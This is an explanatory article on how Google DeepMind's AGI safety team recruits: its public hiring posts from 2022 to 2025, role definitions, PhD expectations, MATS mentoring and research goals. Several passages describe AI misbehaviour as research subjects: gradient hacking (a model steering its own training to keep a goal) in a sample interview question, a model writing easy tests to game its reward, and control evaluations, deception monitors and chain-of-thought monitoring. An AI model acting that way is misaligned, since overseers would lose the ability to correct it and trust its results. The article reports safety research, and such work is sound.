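# How Google DeepMind's AGI safety team recruits: its public posts and the people it looks for

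## The team and its first public posts, 2016 to August 2024

The AGI Safety and Alignment Team (ASAT) is the main group at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, working on technical ways to prevent catastrophe from advanced AI. Google (2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. Alignment means getting an AI system to do what people want. Rohin Shah, a computer scientist with a PhD from the University of California, Berkeley, leads the team.

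DeepMind began in 2010 and has had an AGI safety team since 2016. Since 2022 the team's leaders have recruited through long public posts as well as ordinary job advertisements. The posts appear on LessWrong, a discussion site with a long-standing interest in AI risk; its sister site for technical research, the Alignment Forum; and the EA Forum, which serves the effective altruism movement. Many readers there already believe that AI could threaten human survival, so the posts can focus on how the team works and who it wants to hire. Readers also ask questions in the comments, and the replies contain some of the most specific information about hiring.

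In its early years the team looked mainly for academic researchers. Jan Leike, then a research scientist at DeepMind, said in the interview *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher* that the safety team would love to hire more people with "a machine learning PhD or equivalent experience". He advised anyone hoping to join to study computer science and mathematics, publish at least one paper before applying for a PhD, and find a supervisor with plenty of time.

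### What the job titles mean

DeepMind has traditionally divided this kind of work among research scientists, research engineers and software engineers. Loosely speaking, a research scientist comes up with original ideas and a research engineer sets up and runs the experiments that test them, according to *Research scientist vs. research engineer*, a general explanation of the two jobs. Unlike the engineer's job, the scientist's typically calls for a PhD or first-author papers at leading conferences.

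The 2022 guide *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment* describes the roles more fully, almost entirely in Shah's words, copied from a careers FAQ. Scientists add value mainly by choosing good projects and leading them, and engineers mainly by carrying projects out quickly. A scientist therefore needs strong "research taste", a sense of which questions are worth pursuing, and can get by with moderate programming skill, while the reverse is true for an engineer. Software engineers build tools that both groups use, such as frameworks for running neural networks too large for one chip, or reorganise shared code so that colleagues can try out ideas faster.

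These boundaries were never strict. An engineer at DeepMind could lead a project after persuading a manager and some collaborators that it was worth doing, but DeepMind expected only scientists to lead projects. Some other laboratories, including Anthropic, had already dropped the distinction and gave everyone the title "member of technical staff".

### The hiring post of May 2022

In May 2022 Shah and Geoffrey Irving advertised jobs on two teams within DeepMind's technical AGI safety group. Shah led the Alignment team and Irving led the Scalable Alignment team. Very roughly, the Alignment team was to come up with approaches to alignment, and the Scalable Alignment team was to get the best ones working on the strongest models available.

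The Alignment team studied how to avoid situations in which an AI system knowingly acts against the wishes of its designers. It ran many small projects at once and judged, largely by conceptual argument, whether a technique could plausibly scale. Shah and Irving acknowledged that this approach let the team move faster but gave it less useful feedback from reality. Some projects were almost philosophical, such as examining arguments about how hard alignment is. Others were experimental, such as building demonstrations of alignment failures, developing tools to understand how language models work, and explaining a puzzling training phenomenon known as grokking. Members had a lot of freedom, but to start a project they had to convince a manager that it would reduce existential risk about as well as the alternatives, and find enough people to work on it. Each project also needed a "theory of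 change", an explanation of how the work would reduce that risk.

The Scalable Alignment team had fewer projects and a more definite plan. It started from the usual way of building an AI assistant, which is to train a model on a huge body of text and then adjust it using human judgements of its answers. In Shah and Irving's view, the human judges might miss subtle errors, the model's real reasoning might stay hidden, and a model that reasoned well in training might still fail in new situations. So the team wanted to help people supervise strong models, make models' explanations match their actual reasoning, and search for rare failures (red teaming).

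Each part of the plan depended on the others. If a model's explanations need not match its reasoning, it can reach a decision first and justify it afterwards. If the explanations do match but people have no help in reading them, they might face terabytes of reasoning. Red teamers also need an agreed way to tell when a failure has occurred. One possible way to help the supervisors was debate, in which two AI agents argue over an answer and a human judge decides who wins. Shah and Irving concluded more generally that AI agents should criticise themselves.

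The different styles of work led to different vacancies.

| Role | Team | What Shah and Irving looked for |
|---|---|---|
| Research scientist | Alignment | A research record, conceptual reasoning and some practical machine learning |
| Research scientist, machine learning | Scalable Alignment | A research record; experience with language processing useful but optional |
| Research scientist, cognitive science | Scalable Alignment | Research in cognitive science and the ability to run experiments with people; no machine learning needed |
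| Research engineer | Both | The ability to reproduce a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours |
| Software engineer | Scalable Alignment | Experience of high-performance code and large shared codebases; no machine learning needed |

The cognitive science role was unusual among the openings. The Scalable Alignment team's methods relied on human judgement, so someone had to find out how reliable that judgement was. Shah and Irving also welcomed people mainly concerned about present-day harm from language models, provided they were keen to remove such harm even where humans struggle to detect it.

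They did not expect engineers of either kind to have a PhD. A research scientist could show comparable research skill instead, "though we do not expect to see such candidates in practice". Other descriptions of the scientist job were stricter. According to the 2022 career guide, DeepMind explicitly required a PhD for research scientists, and in an advertisement for the Alignment team, Google DeepMind described its scientists as people who had done pioneering research in "PhDs, Post-docs or Professorships".

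Shah and Irving thought that people often overestimated what the team wanted. Applicants did not need to have read hundreds of papers on alignment or to have a plan for solving it, but they did need to understand the basic case for working on it and to be able to reason about AI systems that did not yet exist. For example, an interviewer might ask whether an AI assistant that learned about its own training process would "gradient hack", meaning behave in training so as to influence how the training changes it. The question is too vague to have a correct answer, and candidates could ask what the term meant. Interviewers wanted to see how candidates approached a confusing problem, because alignment researchers face such problems all the time.

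In the comments, a reader asked whether a scientist on the Alignment team would have to pass a coding test. Shah replied that there would be a coding interview but no fixed bar, and could imagine hiring someone who did "merely okay" in the machine learning interview and rather badly in the coding one, if that person's past work and other interviews showed excellent conceptual reasoning. Some knowledge of machine learning still mattered, because Shah did not trust conceptual arguments from people with very little understanding of how AI systems work in practice. The application form also asked candidates why they were interested in alignment because, Shah explained, it was otherwise hard to tell people who lacked the interest from people who had not bothered to write about it.

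All the jobs were in London, with part of the week worked from home. Applicants could come from any country but had to be willing to move there. One commenter guessed that this would put off 90% of interested people who lived elsewhere. Shah agreed that the team lost a lot of potential talent, but said that working in person made people more productive and that the rule applied across DeepMind. Shah was not convinced enough of the value of remote work to push for an exception.

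A year later, Shah told Wiblin and Harris (2023), in *Rohin Shah on DeepMind*, that the bottleneck in scaling up conceptual and algorithmic progress was generally "people who could lead research projects or build a team". Adding staff could expand the work of having humans look for bad behaviour in a model, but new ideas in interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) or oversight needed somebody with good research intuitions who could direct a group while the plan kept changing. Shah also thought that interpretability suited people who like linear algebra and the details of a messy system, while oversight suited those who enjoy designing elegant theoretical methods, though they would still have to test them.

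### The summary of August 2024

By 2024 the two teams had merged and Irving had left. UKTN (2024) reported that the British government's AI Safety Institute announced his appointment that February. Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024) gave the next major public account of the work in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, which they published on the Alignment Forum on 20 August. A copy on the team's Substack newsletter is labelled October 2024. The post summarised research and listed no vacancies, but it gave prospective applicants the fullest picture yet of the team they would be joining.

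ASAT now had two halves, AGI Alignment and Frontier Safety. AGI Alignment contained the subteams on interpretability and oversight. Frontier Safety tested Google's strongest models for dangerous capabilities and developed the Frontier Safety Framework, the company's policy for running such tests and deciding on safeguards. Anca Dragan, Shah, Allan Dafoe and Dave Orr led the team, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, was the executive sponsor.

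The team sat inside a larger AI Safety and Alignment organisation under Dragan, a Berkeley professor who, according to TechCrunch, planned to split the working week between the university and DeepMind. The organisation also included Gemini Safety, which handled safety training for the current versions of Gemini, Google's main family of models. Another of its teams, Voices of All in Alignment, worked on aligning models with a range of values and viewpoints. This structure matters to applicants because much of the day-to-day work of making Gemini safe happened outside ASAT.

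Shah and colleagues described three "big bets" they had made over the previous eighteen months. They worked on amplified oversight because a model needs the right feedback in training to avoid posing a catastrophic risk, and on frontier safety to find out whether models were capable of causing a catastrophe. The third bet, interpretability, might help with both.

Anthropic and OpenAI already had policies similar to the Frontier Safety Framework. Shah and colleagues thought the difference was Google's size, because Google puts its models into many products and a small team had to win agreement from many more people. Commentators had pointed out that the framework contained no commitments. Shah and colleagues agreed, but answered that the science was at an early stage and that the important thing was whether the work got done. As evidence, they cited their tests of Gemini 1.5, which they considered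 sufficient to rule out extreme risk with high confidence.

**Interpretability.** Most of the team's recent interpretability work had been on sparse autoencoders, a method it later moved away from as it turned to production models. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a very large set, in the hope that a person can understand each feature. The team designed two improved versions and used blinded studies to check that their features were no harder to interpret. It then released Gemma Scope, a free collection of sparse autoencoders covering every layer of two of Google's smaller open models, which were small enough for academics to use but large enough to behave in interesting ways.

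Earlier projects had mixed results. One showed that methods developed on small models could partly explain how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, turns its answer to a multiple-choice question into the right letter. Another failed to explain how models store facts, though it ruled out some simple theories. A third, Tracr, produced artificial models whose inner workings were known in advance, so that researchers could test their tools on them. Fewer people used Tracr than the team had hoped, because its models are quite unlike ordinary trained ones.

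The goal of **amplified oversight** was to supervise an AI system's behaviour in any one situation about as well as a human who fully understood all the reasons behind it, even when the system's abilities far exceed ours. Most of the work concerned debate, and there was progress on the theory. In the original theory, perfect debaters allow a judge with limited computing time to settle any problem in PSPACE, the very large class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. But real AI systems are not perfect, so a dishonest debater can break an easy problem into hard pieces that an ideal opponent could answer but a real one could not.

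The team's newer protocol, doubly-efficient debate, lets an honest debater with limited computing time prove its case even against a dishonest one with unlimited time. But the honest debater's work still grows with the length of an argument a human could judge, and the team wanted it to depend instead on the length of an argument an AI could judge.

The experiments were disappointing. The team used existing models, without training them to debate, and Shah and colleagues reported three results:

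- Where the debaters had information that the judge lacked, theory suggested that debate should work about as well as giving the judge all the information. It did significantly worse.
- Where everyone had the same information, weak judges did no better with a debate than without one.
- There was only limited evidence that stronger debaters made judges much more accurate. Debate needs this to be true if it is to work in the long run.

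Shah and colleagues thought the debaters' arguments were quite good and that the problem was the models acting as judges. They planned to train better judges first and then the debaters. This diagnosis was reasonable, but it rested on their qualitative impression of the debates, and they had not yet done the training that would test it.

One commenter doubted that debate could work when the judge lacks the necessary concepts. For example, an inventor might show your boss a box that supposedly produces electricity forever. The box does produce a little, and you can't explain why it must eventually stop if your boss has never heard of the conservation of energy. A member of the team replied that the debaters would keep splitting the dispute into smaller claims until they reached one the judge could check, and that the judge would not need to understand the rest. The commenter thought some gaps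 in understanding were too wide for this. The team member did not expect any gap to be too wide to close with unlimited time and explanation, and hoped to keep the gaps small by using each generation of AI to help align the next.

The grokking project, which began as the kind of open-ended inquiry the 2022 post advertised, also fell short, but in a different way. Grokking happens when a neural network has learned its training examples almost perfectly and then, after much more training, becomes dramatically better at examples it has never seen. The team found an explanation and used it to predict several new effects, which experiments confirmed. But the work was meant to make AI safer, and in 2023 Shah told Wiblin and Harris that this part "hasn't fully panned out". By August 2024 the team had concluded that it mostly hadn't, and had decided to put no more effort into this line of research.

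The team did some of its research with people outside the company. Seven members, including Farquhar, Arthur Conmy and Neel Nanda, had mentored researchers through MATS, a programme that pairs aspiring AI safety researchers with established ones. Nanda's group alone had produced more than ten papers.

### How big the team was, and what it left to others

Shah and colleagues reported that the team grew by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% in 2024 up to August, which made it about 1.9 times as large as at the start of 2023 (1.39 × 1.37 ≈ 1.90). When a reader asked for the actual number, the reply was that anything between 30 and 50 people was defensible, depending on whom one counted. If the team is defined the same way at both dates, it had roughly 16 to 26 people at the start of 2023 and a net gain of roughly 14 to 24 over the next twenty months. The person who calculated the growth figures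 used one arbitrary definition of the team, but expected other definitions to give similar results. The figures don't separate new hires from people who moved from elsewhere in Google, but in either case a large part of the team was new.

Another reader asked whether this growing team was working on the right things. The reader argued that its "bread and butter" should be practical safety work, in which researchers attack today's models, build defences and repeat the process. In the reader's view, a company like Google DeepMind was better placed than a university to do this because it had access to the models' internals, the systems around them and large amounts of computing power.

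The team replied that Google DeepMind did a lot of this work, mostly in other teams. Gemini Safety, for instance, ran automated red teaming. Outsiders saw little of this work because turning known techniques into working safeguards is mainly an operational job and rarely produces a paper. ASAT contributed too, and there was no sharp line between the two groups. But most of the work of making a current product safe has little relevance to the problems ASAT was set up to solve, especially misalignment. The team member guessed that focusing only on practice would slow the research down by about a factor of ten.

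The team member still thought some practical work was worthwhile, because it reveals problems that nobody would have thought of otherwise and because the team would one day have to apply its own research. But the team member did not want it to be the main activity, "at least while models are still not that capable".

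## The 2025 calls: engineers first, and no PhD required

On 17 February 2025, six months after that exchange, the team opened its next public round of hiring. In a post on the Alignment Forum and LessWrong, Shah invited research scientists and research engineers to join ASAT at Google DeepMind. Strong software engineers with some background in machine learning could apply for the research engineer role. The first batch of hires would lean towards engineers. The team would use the same applications for hiring later in the year, which Shah expected to be more evenly split.

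A commenter on LessWrong objected that this made safety research look like an afterthought to testing models. Rohin Shah replied that the round was small compared with the whole team and was "really just correcting a minor imbalance". Shah guessed that the team would go back to hiring a mix around mid-2025. That may well have been true of the job titles, but the team also emphasized engineering heavily in a research vacancy it advertised a week later.

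Some of the openings were in a small engineering group that builds and maintains software for ASAT's researchers. Vikrant Varma, who ran the group, later asked Neel Nanda to mention it in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. Nanda said that a fast engineer comfortable in deep, complex systems could make a big difference there while knowing almost nothing about research or machine learning, especially if they already worked at Google.

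Shah said the team's biggest bottleneck by far was people. None of its projects was short of computing power. Shah guessed that, for any increase below 25%, adding staff would do about ten times as much good as adding the same percentage of computing power. Above 25%, an extra person could make things worse if the team grew quickly enough.

Earlier jobs were only in London, but most of these could be in San Francisco, Mountain View, London or possibly New York, with part of the week at home. Shah promised to keep the application form open only until noon Pacific time on 28 February, eleven days after the post, though a copy of the scientist advertisement gives the deadline as 7 March. The team probably would not run another public round in 2025, so he urged people to apply even if they could not start until much later.

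Applicants also had to choose between ASAT and Gemini Safety, which was recruiting at the same time. Shah described ASAT as more driven by research and Gemini Safety as more focused on execution and implementation. The choice determined which team read the application first, and each team's reviewers were worse at judging candidates for the other. Interviews varied by role but usually had about three stages and took four to eight hours in total.

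### Who needed a PhD

Shah did not expect research engineers or software engineers to have a PhD. Google DeepMind did not require one of research scientists either, "if you can demonstrate comparable research skill". The rule was the same in 2022, but Shah and Irving added at the time that they did not expect to see such scientists in practice. Shah left that remark out in 2025.

Google DeepMind's formal job advertisement, *Research Scientist, Gemini Safety / AGI Safety & Alignment*, put slightly more emphasis on a PhD. It asked for "extensive research experience" with deep learning or foundation models (large models that can serve many purposes), and gave a PhD in machine learning as an example. It also listed as advantages a PhD in computer science or a field related to machine learning, publications at leading conferences, and experience training large language models.

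The post and the advertisement are consistent, since both require research ability but not a PhD. Still, someone who read only the advertisement could easily conclude that scientists normally have a PhD. An applicant without one could meet the requirement, but would need other evidence of research skill and would lack one of the listed advantages.

According to the advertisement, Google DeepMind wanted scientists who could design experiments and run them in Python on real AI systems. They should plan for their work to affect production systems, the ones customers use, on a timescale between "immediately" and "a few years". There was still room for conceptual work. One research area was safety cases, which are arguments, backed by experiments, that a particular AI system is safe. Another was control evaluations, in which researchers assume that a model is working against them and test how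 much harm it could do. Candidates needed expertise in the area they applied for, though the team would also consider someone who could lead a new one. For jobs in the United States, base pay ranged from $136,000 to $245,000, plus a bonus and shares.

### The question about gradient hacking

Shah still thought that people often overestimated what the team was looking for, and he repeated almost word for word the 2022 advice that applicants didn't need to have read widely on alignment or have a plan for solving it.

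Shah also kept the sample interview question from 2022, about whether a helpful AI agent would gradient hack once it found out about its training. A gradient shows how to adjust each of a neural network's internal numbers to improve its performance on the training task. An AI that gradient hacks would try to steer those adjustments, perhaps to protect a goal that training would otherwise remove.

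A candidate might start with the agent's motives. If the agent wants only what its user wants, and the user wants the training to go ahead, it has no obvious reason to interfere. But if it believes the training will make it less helpful, it could see interfering as a way of helping.

The candidate might then ask whether the agent could do it. The agent would need to know how a particular answer will change billions of numbers, not just that training exists, and it would need enough control over its own behaviour to use that knowledge. The answer depends on the agent's exact goals, how much it knows and how the training works, which the interviewer hasn't specified.

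This is why the question has no correct answer, and why Google DeepMind judged candidates on how they approached it. The exercise favours people who notice what is missing from a question over people who have memorised the literature, which fits Shah's advice that little reading was necessary.

### The Applied Interpretability call

On 24 February, a week after Shah's post, Arthur Conmy and Nanda advertised a more specific job. Nanda leads the interpretability team, and Conmy was to run a new subteam within it, with the new hire as its only other member at first. Google DeepMind wanted the subteam to make methods based on models' internals a standard tool for keeping its production models safe.

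Conmy and Nanda expected the new hire to spend about half the time on original research and half on implementing existing methods, though the split would vary a lot. The implementation work might include helping to build probes (small classifiers that read a model's internal activity) to detect people using a deployed model for cyberattacks. The research would involve finding other practical problems that such methods might solve, and working out how.

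Conmy had recently done a project of this kind with Gemini Safety, using model internals to catch breaches of Google's existing safety policies. The stakes were fairly low, but the project required solving a series of awkward infrastructure problems in the highly optimised code that runs Google's models. Conmy and Nanda thought the work was valuable even for someone who cares only about extreme risks, because it set a precedent and later projects could reuse the software.

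Conmy and Nanda wanted the hire to judge methods by their results. Very few interpretability techniques were used in production, so it was hard to know whether the field's tools helped. The subteam would try simple techniques first and compare them with strong alternatives. If reading a model's internals worked no better than rewriting its system prompt, the subteam should move on to another problem. They conceded that probing might not count as interpretability, since it doesn't translate a model's concepts into human ones, but they were happy to use it.

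Google DeepMind's clearest warning to applicants was that they would have "much less autonomy than you would in a typical PhD". ASAT's researchers could mostly choose their own projects, but the two members of this subteam would work as a unit and stay within its remit. Conmy, Nanda and Shah would set the direction, and Conmy would typically make the final decision. The hire might sometimes have to apply a known technique because someone needed it soon. But in a subteam of two, the hire would also have a lot of influence over strategy, and Conmy and Nanda said they welcomed constructive disagreement.

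They were looking for someone who:

- had experience of machine learning engineering and some hands-on interpretability research on language models;
- could quickly start doing useful work on production models, which put a premium on fast, excellent engineering;
- could make large improvements to existing methods, and would accept it when a simple method turned out to be enough.

The team said the job would probably not suit people who strongly valued autonomy and had idiosyncratic views about what to research. Recruits would also have to put up with messy, frustrating systems and some tedious engineering. Some results would involve details of Gemini that the company could not publish, although researchers could often get round this by repeating the work on an open model.

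Both scientists and engineers could apply, and both would split their time in the same half-and-half way. For this job, at least, the old distinction between the two roles meant little in practice. A scientist with only moderate programming skill, which the 2022 career guide had said was enough to get by, would have struggled.

### Nanda's advice on getting hired

Nanda gave broader advice in the interview with 80,000 Hours, which Wiblin recorded on 21 July 2025. Nanda was 26 and had only an undergraduate degree. He had joined DeepMind as an individual researcher and took over the interpretability team a few months later, when its leader stepped down. He credited his success mostly to luck, because he had entered a tiny field just before it grew, so his career is not a very reliable guide for others.

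According to Nanda, AI companies mainly want proven research ability and engineering skill. By engineering he meant the ability to work in a codebase that hundreds of people have written and nobody can hold in their head, and to know when to investigate a problem in detail and when to leave code alone. He considered the short puzzles common in coding interviews not very useful. The skill he described is hard to learn outside a large technology company, but a good enough researcher can make up for not having it, and quick, rough code is often enough for academic or independent research.

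Coding agents, AI systems that write and run code, had improved a lot in the previous six to twelve months. Nanda expected them to take over this senior kind of engineering much later than simpler programming. But he already thought that anyone writing code without a language model was doing something wrong, unless they were doing it to learn. A year later, ASAT applied this view to its own engineering interviews.

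Nanda described a paper as "a portable credential" for researchers. If the work is good and people at a laboratory have time to notice it, it matters little whether the author wrote it at a famous university or alone. A prestigious PhD mainly makes people more likely to look. Nanda therefore recommended telling researchers at a laboratory about relevant work, and even contacting people there when applying for an advertised job. He admitted that this often fails, and suggested writing to junior researchers, who get fewer emails and have more time to reply. Shah, however, had asked readers of the February post to leave comments and not to email the team individually.

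### Whether to do a PhD, and when to leave

Wiblin asked whether it still made sense to spend four to six years on a PhD when AI was moving so fast. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that the common mistake is to assume that one has to finish. He sees a PhD as a place to gain skills, and says a student who gets a better opportunity can often take a year's leave of absence and should sometimes drop out. In his view, the PhD has already served its purpose if the student gets a research job at a serious organisation and expects it to go better than the PhD.

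Nanda's example was Josh Engels, who had done excellent interpretability research as a PhD student. Nanda was already convinced of his ability and persuaded him to leave a few years early to join the team at Google DeepMind. Nanda called himself "very biased" about this, and his own team did gain a researcher. Engels's case supports leaving a PhD once it has led to good research and a good offer, but it is much weaker evidence about whether to skip one.

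Nanda also saw an advantage in staying in a PhD. The field still needs people who can come up with new research agendas, and a PhD is often a better place to learn this because students can work on whatever they want, which managers in industry allow less often. Some people Nanda respects recommend PhDs for this reason, and think that being left alone for a while to find a direction is one of the best ways to learn how to set one. This argument is strong in ASAT's case, because Shah had said in 2023 that people able to lead research projects were the bottleneck for new ideas. An engineer who joins early may be very useful to the team but get less practice at the skill it found hardest to hire for.

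PhD students have this freedom but often get little support, and Nanda knew many who had been miserable. Companies tend to offer more resources, larger projects and better engineering training, but he thought the differences between individual teams usually matter more than the difference between universities and companies. The most famous supervisors are often the worst, because they are too busy or have never learned to manage people. Nanda advised anyone considering a team to talk candidly with its current members, and to stay away if a well-regarded supervisor's students had bad things to say.

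### Mentoring as a way in

People can also work with ASAT members before applying for a job. In February 2025, about ten members were doing substantial mentoring outside the company. According to Google DeepMind, they had supervised around 50 researchers over the previous year, who produced about 25 papers. Shah tended to recommend outside mentoring when someone on the team wanted to do important work that didn't need Google's models or computing power. The mentoring continued, and *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) reports that the team had advised on over 70 pieces of outside work in the past two years.

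Nanda does most of his mentoring through MATS, and he tells people who email him for mentorship to apply there. His selection process is unusually demanding. For the round that closed on 29 August 2025, applicants had to spend about 12 hours, and at most 20, on an interpretability problem of their choice and write up what they had learned. They could spend up to two more hours on a summary. About 32 people advanced to a five-week online exploration phase, which ended with two weeks of full-time research in pairs. Roughly eight of them, chosen largely based on that research, then had twelve weeks in Berkeley to write a paper.

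Nanda did this to find people who were good at research but did not look impressive on paper. He wanted applications that taught him something new, with a clear hypothesis and evidence for and against it. He strongly encouraged applicants to use language models for code and writing, because he wanted to know how well they would do with the tools they would really have. They were still responsible for the quality, and he would reject anything that read like careless machine-written text.

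The results suggest that newcomers had a real chance. In the cohort before that round, five of Nanda's eight researchers had minimal prior experience with this kind of research. Conmy and Engels, by contrast, had each written several good papers in the field before Nanda mentored them through MATS, and both later joined his team.

The people chosen from the August round worked in person from 5 January to 27 March 2026. *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (Ha, 2025) announced the next round, with a deadline of 23 December 2025, an online phase in February and early March, and an in-person phase from 1 June to 21 August. It had the same number of places as the August round, about 32 online and about eight in person.

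Once the in-person phase begins, Nanda meets each pair for an hour and a half a week. He can supervise so many people in so little time because they do the coding and he judges which problems and experiments are worth pursuing. He told 80,000 Hours that people can learn within hours whether their code works, but that it may take months to find out whether a project was a good idea. He therefore advises beginners to learn the practical skills first and rely on a mentor's research taste while they develop their own.

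Conmy similarly puts a high value on speed in the people he mentors. On his MATS page for the Winter 2027 programme, *Arthur Conmy*, he writes that he finds it easier to steer a project than to teach someone to work quickly from scratch. He also plans to interview people from Nanda's research sprint whom Nanda cannot take on, so those who miss one of the eight places may still find a mentor. Some earlier participants who missed out found other mentors in the programme, and Nanda helped eight to ten of them turn their sprint projects into papers.

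By July 2025 Nanda had mentored about 50 people, and seven of them worked at frontier AI companies. That is a good rate for a small and competitive field, though it counts other companies as well as Google DeepMind. In its July 2026 hiring post, Google DeepMind reported that many alumni of ASAT's mentoring worked full-time in AI safety, some at Google DeepMind but many at Anthropic, OpenAI, the British government's AI Security Institute and elsewhere. The team regards the mentoring as an investment in the field and encourages members who value outside research to advise on it.

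The next general MATS programme runs from 19 January to 10 April 2027, again with mentors from Google DeepMind. MATS pays its fellows $6,400 a month and covers housing, meals and travel. Those on technical projects can also spend up to $16,000 a month on computing.

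## How the team chooses its work, and its move towards implementation, 2025 to mid-2026

ASAT mostly lets its members choose their own projects. In the February 2025 post, Shah said they could work on anything if they convinced him that it had a decent theory of change and found enough collaborators to keep it moving at a reasonable pace. The Alignment team had worked much the same way in 2022. Frontier Safety, the half of ASAT that tests models for dangerous capabilities, assigned people to tasks somewhat more often.

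Shah had no neat answer to how the team sets priorities, because they depended on every member's skills and opinions. He guessed that his own views determined roughly half of the outcome, partly through formal authority and partly because colleagues came to agree with him or deferred to him. He called the figure "completely made up", but applicants can still expect his judgement to matter a great deal.

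### Roofshots and comparative advantage

Shah prefers "roofshots" to moonshots. A moonshot is an attempt at a research breakthrough. A roofshot is a more modest and often fairly obvious project. The hard part is seeing early that the work will be needed and then doing it well. Shah thinks a steady run of roofshots would achieve more than a moonshot, and sooner, because most fields seem to make impressive progress this way.

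Roofshots can still be research, and one of Shah's examples was MONA, a training method that stops an AI system from learning certain ways of cheating. Suppose a model has to write tests for a program and then write the program. It might learn to write very easy tests, because the program will then pass them and earn a high score. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward for the finished program also strengthens whatever the model did earlier, including writing bad tests. With MONA, an overseer scores the tests by how useful they look for the rest of the job, and the later result doesn't affect that score. Training then gives the model no incentive to write easy tests, even if the overseer would never have noticed the trick.

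The drawback is that the model can't learn from a brilliant move if the overseer doesn't see its value. Shah told 80,000 Hours that the underlying idea was very old, and that the team's main contribution was showing that it works with existing language models.

A strategy of roofshots would fail if making AI safe required an idea that nobody has had yet. Shah is fairly relaxed about this because he expects AI to improve smoothly as companies add computing power and labour, so many problems should appear while there is still time to work on them. If AI improved in a sudden jump instead, this approach could leave the team badly prepared. The team usually plans between three months and five years ahead, and Shah thought it would be "sheer hubris" to claim to have foreseen every problem with superintelligence.

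Shah also wanted projects to use at least one of two advantages that ASAT has over outside researchers. Google DeepMind can build the results into its own practice, even if not straight away, and the team has access to a large laboratory's resources, such as huge amounts of computing power, the weights of the best models (the numbers that define them) and confidential knowledge of the latest research.

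He used to think the team should work on whatever seemed most important, because its members were talented enough to do it better than most other groups. He still thought they were that talented, and gave the grokking work as an example. But he now thought so much important work drew on one of the two advantages that it made sense to leave the rest to outsiders, often with a member of ASAT as mentor.

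### Bureaucracy, infrastructure and computing power

In the February post, Shah responded to some people in AI safety who thought that bureaucracy at Google DeepMind stifled all productivity. He accepted that the bureaucracy sometimes tried to block things for silly reasons, and that the team then took important cases to someone more senior. He found this annoying, but said it didn't happen often to any one researcher. Bureaucracy also caused significant delays, though people could work on other projects while they waited.

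Shah thought the engineering infrastructure was very good compared with realistic alternatives. Experiments took longer and software libraries broke more often than during his PhD, mainly because his PhD research had needed less computing power. Work that runs across many chips is complicated at any company, and companies will sometimes waste researchers' time to make better use of expensive hardware. He said Google makes everything "medium hard", including things that are normally easy and things that are normally impossible. For small models that fit on a single chip, the team tried to use outside tools, at least early in a project. Some of Google's production tools made little sense for research, but Google has teams for every layer of the system, down to the chips, so somebody could nearly always help.

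Shah didn't expect the team to run short of computing power in the foreseeable future. By his estimate, adding four people to a team of 40 would do about ten times as much good as adding 10% more computing power. He was guessing, and he was trying to hire, but the estimate is plausible for a team that already had the computing power it needed.

Shah claimed that ASAT produced about as much per person as the safety teams at other AI companies, or more. He based this on a rough comparison of paper counts and team sizes, which he called a "very dumb baseline". In 2023 and 2024, Google DeepMind and Anthropic produced similar numbers of papers on AGI safety, and OpenAI produced fewer. Anthropic probably had a substantially larger safety team, and OpenAI's was probably about the same size as Google DeepMind's until people started to leave.

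The team sizes and paper counts are both uncertain. The team put its 2024 size at 30 to 50 people, and that range alone can change the estimate of papers per person by a factor of about 1.7 (50 ÷ 30).

Counting papers is also difficult. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) found 80 technical safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. The researchers searched the companies' websites, and also searched a large collection of preprints for keywords in titles. Conmy, commenting on a LessWrong post that shared the study (Stein-Perlman, *IAPS*, 2024), said the data missed about half of Google DeepMind's interpretability output. Delaney replied that most of the missing papers had not turned up in either search. The study also included some of Anthropic's regular research updates, because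 Anthropic's website listed them as papers, but left out Google DeepMind blog posts that Conmy considered just as good.

Conmy's correction helps Shah's case, because it means that Google DeepMind had published more than the study found. But it also shows how much the results depend on how papers are counted. Stein-Perlman called paper counts crude because they ignore quality and can miss valuable work that isn't a paper. Shah acknowledged that quality matters and that each company's unpublished work is hard to estimate. The counts give reason to doubt that bureaucracy had crippled the team, but they are too rough to show that its members were more productive than Anthropic's.

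### The six goals for 2025

Shah listed six things he hoped ASAT would accomplish by the end of 2025. He guessed it would manage four or five, allowing for small departures from the wording.

| Goal for the end of 2025 | Outcome, on public evidence up to July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish a plan for AGI safety that goes beyond the capabilities covered by the Frontier Safety Framework | Met in April 2025 |
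| Develop safeguards against misuse and sketch a safety case based on them | Safeguards in use; safety case cannot be settled |
| Develop more tests for abilities such as stealth, build monitors for deceptive models, and sketch a safety case based on monitoring | Tests published and monitors in use; safety case cannot be settled |
| Study in depth how models reason in writing, and how monitoring of that reasoning might break down | Met |
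| Show that some form of debate beats strong alternatives on a realistic, difficult task | Cannot be settled; experiments unpublished |
| Have safeguards based on models' internals ready to use, and better than those based on behaviour | Probably met |

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out a plan for AGI safety. It concentrates on misuse, where a person deliberately uses AI to do harm, and misalignment, where the AI system pursues a goal its developers did not intend. Dragan, Shah and colleagues (2025) announced the plan on 2 April in *Taking a responsible path to AGI* and called it a "vital roadmap".

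They also briefly outlined how the different measures could be combined into safety cases. Shah's goals were more specific, as he wanted sketches that the team could quickly complete once a model became dangerous. Shah and Farquhar mention no such sketches in their July 2026 summary, but most of the work on safeguards is unpublished, so the team may have written some.

The rest of the third goal went better. *Google Deepmind*, an outside list of the laboratory's safety research in 2025, includes a paper on tests for stealth and situational awareness. The tests measure whether a model can act without its overseers noticing and how much it understands about its own circumstances. ASAT also worked with Google's security teams to build monitors into Google's internal AI agents.

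**Written reasoning.** When the team began this work, it mostly heard that a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer, was often unfaithful and therefore useless for monitoring. ASAT's researchers replied that unfaithful reasoning mostly occurs on easy tasks, where the model doesn't need to write its reasoning down to get the right answer. It does need to on hard tasks, because a transformer, the usual design for a language model, passes information through its layers in one direction and can only bring a result from a late layer back to an early one by writing it down. A model that plans something complicated and harmful should therefore leave some trace of its plan.

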